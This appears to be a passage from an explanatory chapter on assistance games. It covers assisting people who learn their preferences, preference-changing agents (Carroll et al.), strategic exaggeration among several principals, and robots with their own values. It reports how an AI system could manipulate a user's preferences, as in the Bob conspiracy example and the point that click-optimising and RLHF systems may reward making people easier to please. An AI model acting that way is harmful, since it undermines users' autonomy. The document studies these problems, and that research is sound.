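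| Cup | She asks for | What this tells the robot | Robot serves | Does she enjoy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Nothing yet | Light | No |
| 2 | Dark | Cup 1 was bad | Dark | Yes |
| 3 | Dark | Cup 2 was good | Dark | Yes |
| 4 | Dark | Cup 3 was good | Dark | No |
| 5 | Light | Cup 4 was bad | Dark | Yes |

By the fifth cup, the robot knows that she did not enjoy the one light cup she had and enjoyed two of the three dark ones. If it started by treating every rate of enjoyment as equally likely, it now expects her to enjoy a light cup with probability 1/3 and a dark one with probability 3/5. It therefore serves the dark roast, although she has just asked for the light.

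If she enjoys 80 per cent of dark cups and 40 per cent of light ones, then on her own she will drink light roast a quarter of the time in the long run, because she leaves the dark roast after every bad cup. With the robot's help, that share can shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues prove that when rewards are either 0 or 1, a robot assisting someone who follows this rule can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

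### Mistaking learning for preference

If the person knows her preferences and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can serve whatever she has asked for most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. But the regret of someone who learns her preferences from experience generally grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

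The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that she enjoys half of her dark roast cups but has never tried the light roast, of which she would enjoy 80 per cent. She always asks for the roast with the better record so far. Her first light cup is a bad one, so she goes back to the dark roast. The robot takes her repeated requests as a settled preference and serves only dark roast from then on, so she loses an average of 0.3 points per cup.

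She would have made this mistake without the robot too, but a better robot could correct it. It could serve the light roast again at cups 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, and otherwise serve whatever she has asked for most often. Her record for the light roast would eventually approach 80 per cent, and she would start asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round falls to zero if the robot keeps experimenting, but less and less often, and she asks most often for the option with the best record.

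She can't teach the robot how much she likes a coffee she hardly knows, so the robot has to serve it to her first. It also has to tell her which coffee she is drinking. If she mistook the cup at round 10 for a dark roast, she would attribute her reaction to the wrong roast, and the robot would then misread her next request.

### Is a better learner easier to help?

Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four options. They programmed five kinds of learner and trained a neural network to assist each kind. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the learner's total reward, first when the robot had the right model of her and then when it assumed that she already knew what she liked.

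| How the person learns | Right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best record so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to ideal for someone learning alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

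A person who learns better alone isn't necessarily easier to help. The win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with an implied regret of about 7.3 without it. The help brought this poor learner close to the best unassisted learner, who had a regret of 3.2. The Gittins learner did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training, since a robot can always just do what she asks.

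The assistant's success depends more on how much her requests reveal about what she has experienced. Across 12 variants of these strategies, learners whose first five requests carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who chose less randomly were easier to help. At the extreme, she could ignore her own preferences and use her requests as a code, asking for one option after every good result and another after every bad one.

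This works because the robot can ignore the request. In another version of the game, the robot decides each round whether to choose for her or let her choose, and if she chooses, her choice takes effect. She now gets whatever she signals, so win-stay, lose-shift is less appealing. The trained robot first gave her a range of options to try, then let her choose and watched, and finally picked what seemed best. It skipped the first phase if it assumed she already knew her preferences.

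A robot that makes this assumption can have less accurate beliefs about a person's rewards after watching her than before. For three of the five kinds of learner, seeing five choices by someone who was still learning lowered the probability density the robot gave to the true rewards.

In his retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan says the paper's main result is that a robot fails when it ignores the person's learning. He now considers it "pretty obvious" that an informative player can do better in a team than one who would be best alone. He still thinks it is important to model people who discover their preferences by experience, but he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. The paper also trained its robots by brute force, which gives a designer little idea how to use the insight in a practical algorithm. He would have preferred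 a small test with real human data to several of the theorems.

The learners were all programs, and how much a robot would help real people depends heavily on how they explore. A robot trained to help a win-stay, lose-shift learner reduced the reward of the learner that usually picks the option with the best record. The robot trained for that second learner was safer, because it helped all four imperfect learners. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, add a person who avoids risk and let the robot observe rewards, so that it can remove what they call her bias. But treating her caution as a bias rather than a preference is a normative assumption, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't settle.

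### When the agent can change what she wants

In the coffee game, the robot's experiments reveal a taste the person already had, but people also acquire new tastes. If she dislikes the light roast for a month and then comes to love it, the robot may have helped her discover a preference or given her a new one, and her requests would look the same in both cases.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of sequential decisions to cover such changes. In their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the transition rule is

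$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the agent's action can change both the world and θ. They interpret θ broadly, as everything about the person's state of mind that affects her evaluation of events, including her beliefs and emotions.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each showing at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. For simplicity, assume that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state.

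If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories ten times in a row, the total score depends on which of his views are used. It is −1,000 by the views he starts with, +1,000 by the views he ends with, and −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the views he holds at each moment. No policy is best by both his initial and final views, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

Most people would side with ordinary Bob, but the numbers give no reason to. If the system were playing him opera, which he hated until he knew it better, the same numbers could describe a good education. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person counts:

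| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | What hers would have been without the agent | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the agent may not alter how her views develop | Often permits little except inaction |
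| Myopic | Hers now, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that works at once |
| Privileged | That of one version the designer selects | Someone has to justify the selection |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become | A single objection can block any action |

Existing systems follow some of these rules, although nobody chose them. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time roughly follows the real-time rule. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of cases, this rule favours permanently turning someone into a person who is sufficiently easier to satisfy, if the agent can do so and plans far enough ahead. They consider ordinary RLHF for language models closest to the final rule, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

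Following a person's initial wishes isn't always safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this wish encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the agent keeps encouraging him because it still serves the wish he started with.

Changing preferences also affect what an agent should learn from a correction. A person who corrects the agent today may be reporting a preference it helped to create last month, so her latest answer isn't automatically her best one. The agent could show her the likely consequences before her preferences change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. If the assistant expected its reassurance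 to weaken her concern about her health, it could warn her while she was still concerned.

The forecast may influence her, as other explanations can. It also requires knowing how her preferences would change, which Carroll and colleagues assume. They suggest letting the reward function evaluate changes in preferences too, so that she could welcome learning to like opera but refuse to be worn down about her health. But her view of which changes are acceptable might also change.

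### Several people and the incentive to exaggerate

A household robot serves several people with different objectives at once. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximize the total reward of several people. Each person knows her own reward function and wants the robot to maximize it.

Suppose that two people share a kitchen shelf, and the robot asks each of them to show how much of it should hold tea. It then uses the average. She wants 60 per cent and he wants 20, so honest demonstrations produce 40. If she fills the whole shelf with tea, the average rises to 60, exactly what she wanted. If he responds by removing all the tea, it falls to 50. With N people, the best demonstration for her is as close as possible to

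$$N \times \text{what she wants} - \text{the sum of what the others show}$$

Fickinger and colleagues used the same idea to mislead a standard IRL algorithm in a grid world. Their formula is nearly the same as the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to produce instructive demonstrations, but with a different target for the features. Choosing a demonstration for its effect on the robot is good teaching when the robot serves only the person giving it, but it can be manipulation when the robot also serves somebody else.

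No method of combining demonstrations removes this problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, any deterministic method that always gives each person a best strategy, whatever the others do, must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide.

People have more reason to be honest when they have to live with the choices they demonstrate. Otherwise, they may gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose a robot will stock one drink for three housemates, chosen by majority vote with ties broken at random. One housemate votes for coffee and one for tea. The third values cocoa at 0.5, tea at 0.4 and coffee at 0.1. If she votes for cocoa, the three-way tie gives her an expected value of 0.33. If she votes for tea, tea wins and she gets 0.4.

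Now suppose she votes by drinking a cup of her choice. Cocoa gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and tea gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly for cocoa. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), calculates that in votes of this kind, requiring people to drink what they vote for reduces the share of preferences that can make misreporting worthwhile from a third to a ninth. If her own cup mattered enough compared with the robot's choice, she would always do best by voting honestly.

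That paper uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist remarks. Tay's designers wanted it to imitate normal conversation, but its users knew it was learning from them and faced no consequences for sending extreme messages.

Honest choices still may not be enough to find the best compromise. Suppose one person values coffee at 0.51, another values tea at 0.51, and both value cocoa at 0.49. The robot sees the first always drink coffee and the second always drink tea, so it never learns that cocoa would give them a combined 0.98, while coffee or tea would give only 0.51. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot usually carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before, which gives her a reason to reveal her second and third choices too.

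When several people are involved, the robot's explanations can also help by showing how each option would affect everyone, which would reveal the cocoa. But the more the robot tells her about what the others have demonstrated, the more precisely she can exaggerate. One precaution would be to collect everyone's demonstrations before sharing any of them.

### A robot with values of its own

In the site-searching task from the section on explanations, the robot that gives advice can have its own weights for safety and time, unlike the robot in an assistance game. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compares three such robots. The first assumes that the person shares its weights. The second learns her weights and uses them to predict her behaviour, but keeps its own. The third learns her weights and adopts them.

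In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robots started with weights based on earlier participants, who mostly cared more about safety than time. Adopting the person's weights made no significant difference to trust. Participants said they were somewhat less willing to rely on the robot that adapted than on the one that learned nothing, perhaps because they found it less predictable.

In the second experiment, with 24 students, the robots started without this information:

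| | Learns nothing | Learns her weights but keeps its own | Adopts her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance, scored by her own stated weights | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and in how often people followed recommendations were significant, but the difference in performance was not. The robot gained almost nothing from understanding her values without pursuing them. Together, the two experiments also suggest that a good guess about what most people want can work about as well as learning what a particular person wants, at least among similar students. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, found much the same pattern in 12 people. They were still collecting data, though, and those 12 may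 be among the 24, so their result shouldn't count as an independent replication.

In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, differences between the players' values reduced trust mainly when threats were common, but trust could also be low when both players were extremely cautious. Suppose there is a threat at 30 per cent of sites, an injury and a delay each lose 10 points, and both players give safety a weight of 0.9 and time 0.1. Using the armoured robot loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, while going in without it loses 0.3 × 10 × 0.9 = 2.7 points on average. The advice to use the armoured robot is therefore right every time, but at 70 per cent of sites there is no threat, and the advice looks like a waste of time.

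She would judge this robot more fairly if it explained the risk as it stood before she went in. When its values differ from hers, it should also tell her what it is trying to achieve, so she knows when to discount its advice. The experiments didn't test either kind of explanation.

In their paper on the two experiments, Bhat and colleagues say that their setting has "no true reward function", by which they mean that the team doesn't share one. Each participant still stated her own weights on a slider, and the researchers used those weights to score performance.

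### The objection that there is nothing to know

A deeper objection is that a person may have no true reward function, however much experience she has. *The Specification Trap* bases this objection on incommensurable values, which philosophers test for by slightly improving one of two options. Suppose someone can spend a free year caring for her father or playing in an orchestra abroad, and she has no preference between them. The orchestra then offers her another £500. If the two options had been exactly equal, she would now prefer the orchestra, but she may still have no preference. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

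In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right thing to learn. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons in a particular context. They argue that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on, instead of satisfying whatever its user prefers. For example, a hospital's AI assistant should check a dose even if the nurse using it would rather skip the check.

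A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may both choose fair-trade coffee, one for the taste and the other for the farmers. If the fair-trade label turns out to be false, only the second has a reason to switch. A robot whose model of value included these reasons could predict this without waiting for either person to choose again.

A defender of assistance games can reply that θ is only a modelling device. The reward can depend on anything in the state of the world, including who is asking, what role the robot has and what it has promised. For the fair-trade coffee, the features could include taste and the farmers' income. θ could even stand for what the person would want after careful reflection. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Carroll and colleagues class it as a version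 of the privileged rule.

This reply works well for context but less well for norms. A robot can learn that she wants coffee at breakfast and tea when her mother visits, since the mathematics doesn't require θ to be a simple list of likes. But if reading her private letters carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the robot will read them whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000 points by doing so. If the penalty is infinite, the robot can't take any action with a tiny chance of breaking the rule, such as sorting the post. A designer can treat the norm as a constraint instead, but then part of what matters lies outside the reward function.

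The flexibility of θ also weakens the reply. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour there is some reward function that fits it, so finding one that fits a person's behaviour is no evidence that she has it.

The problem is harder if θ is what she would want after years of thought, because she doesn't know that now. Her present choices are evidence about θ only if the robot has a model of how her thinking would develop. The coffee game is an easy version of this problem because each cup gives her a clear result. Thinking about what makes a good life gives no such results. She might also reach different conclusions depending on which books she read first, so somebody would still have to decide which course of reflection defines θ.

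The reply can represent incommensurable values by giving her a set of reward functions rather than one. Suppose one function values the year with her father at 10 and the orchestra at 8, and another reverses these numbers. If she prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher, she prefers neither. Adding £500 to one option, worth 0.1 points under each function, doesn't change this.

But a robot in an assistance game would assume that one of the two functions is hers and that it doesn't know which. If it considers them equally likely, both options average 9, and the extra money would make it choose the orchestra. It would also expect to gain almost a full point by asking which function is correct, and would keep asking even though the question has no answer.

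The robot could instead act only when every function in the set agrees, which is close to the last of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules. This would stop it from choosing for her, but it would also leave it idle whenever her values conflict, even over something it has to decide. When the decision can wait for her, the robot can still help by finding out how much care her father needs or whether the orchestra would hold her place for a year. If she then chooses the orchestra, the robot shouldn't conclude that she valued it more all along, because she may have settled the question only by choosing.
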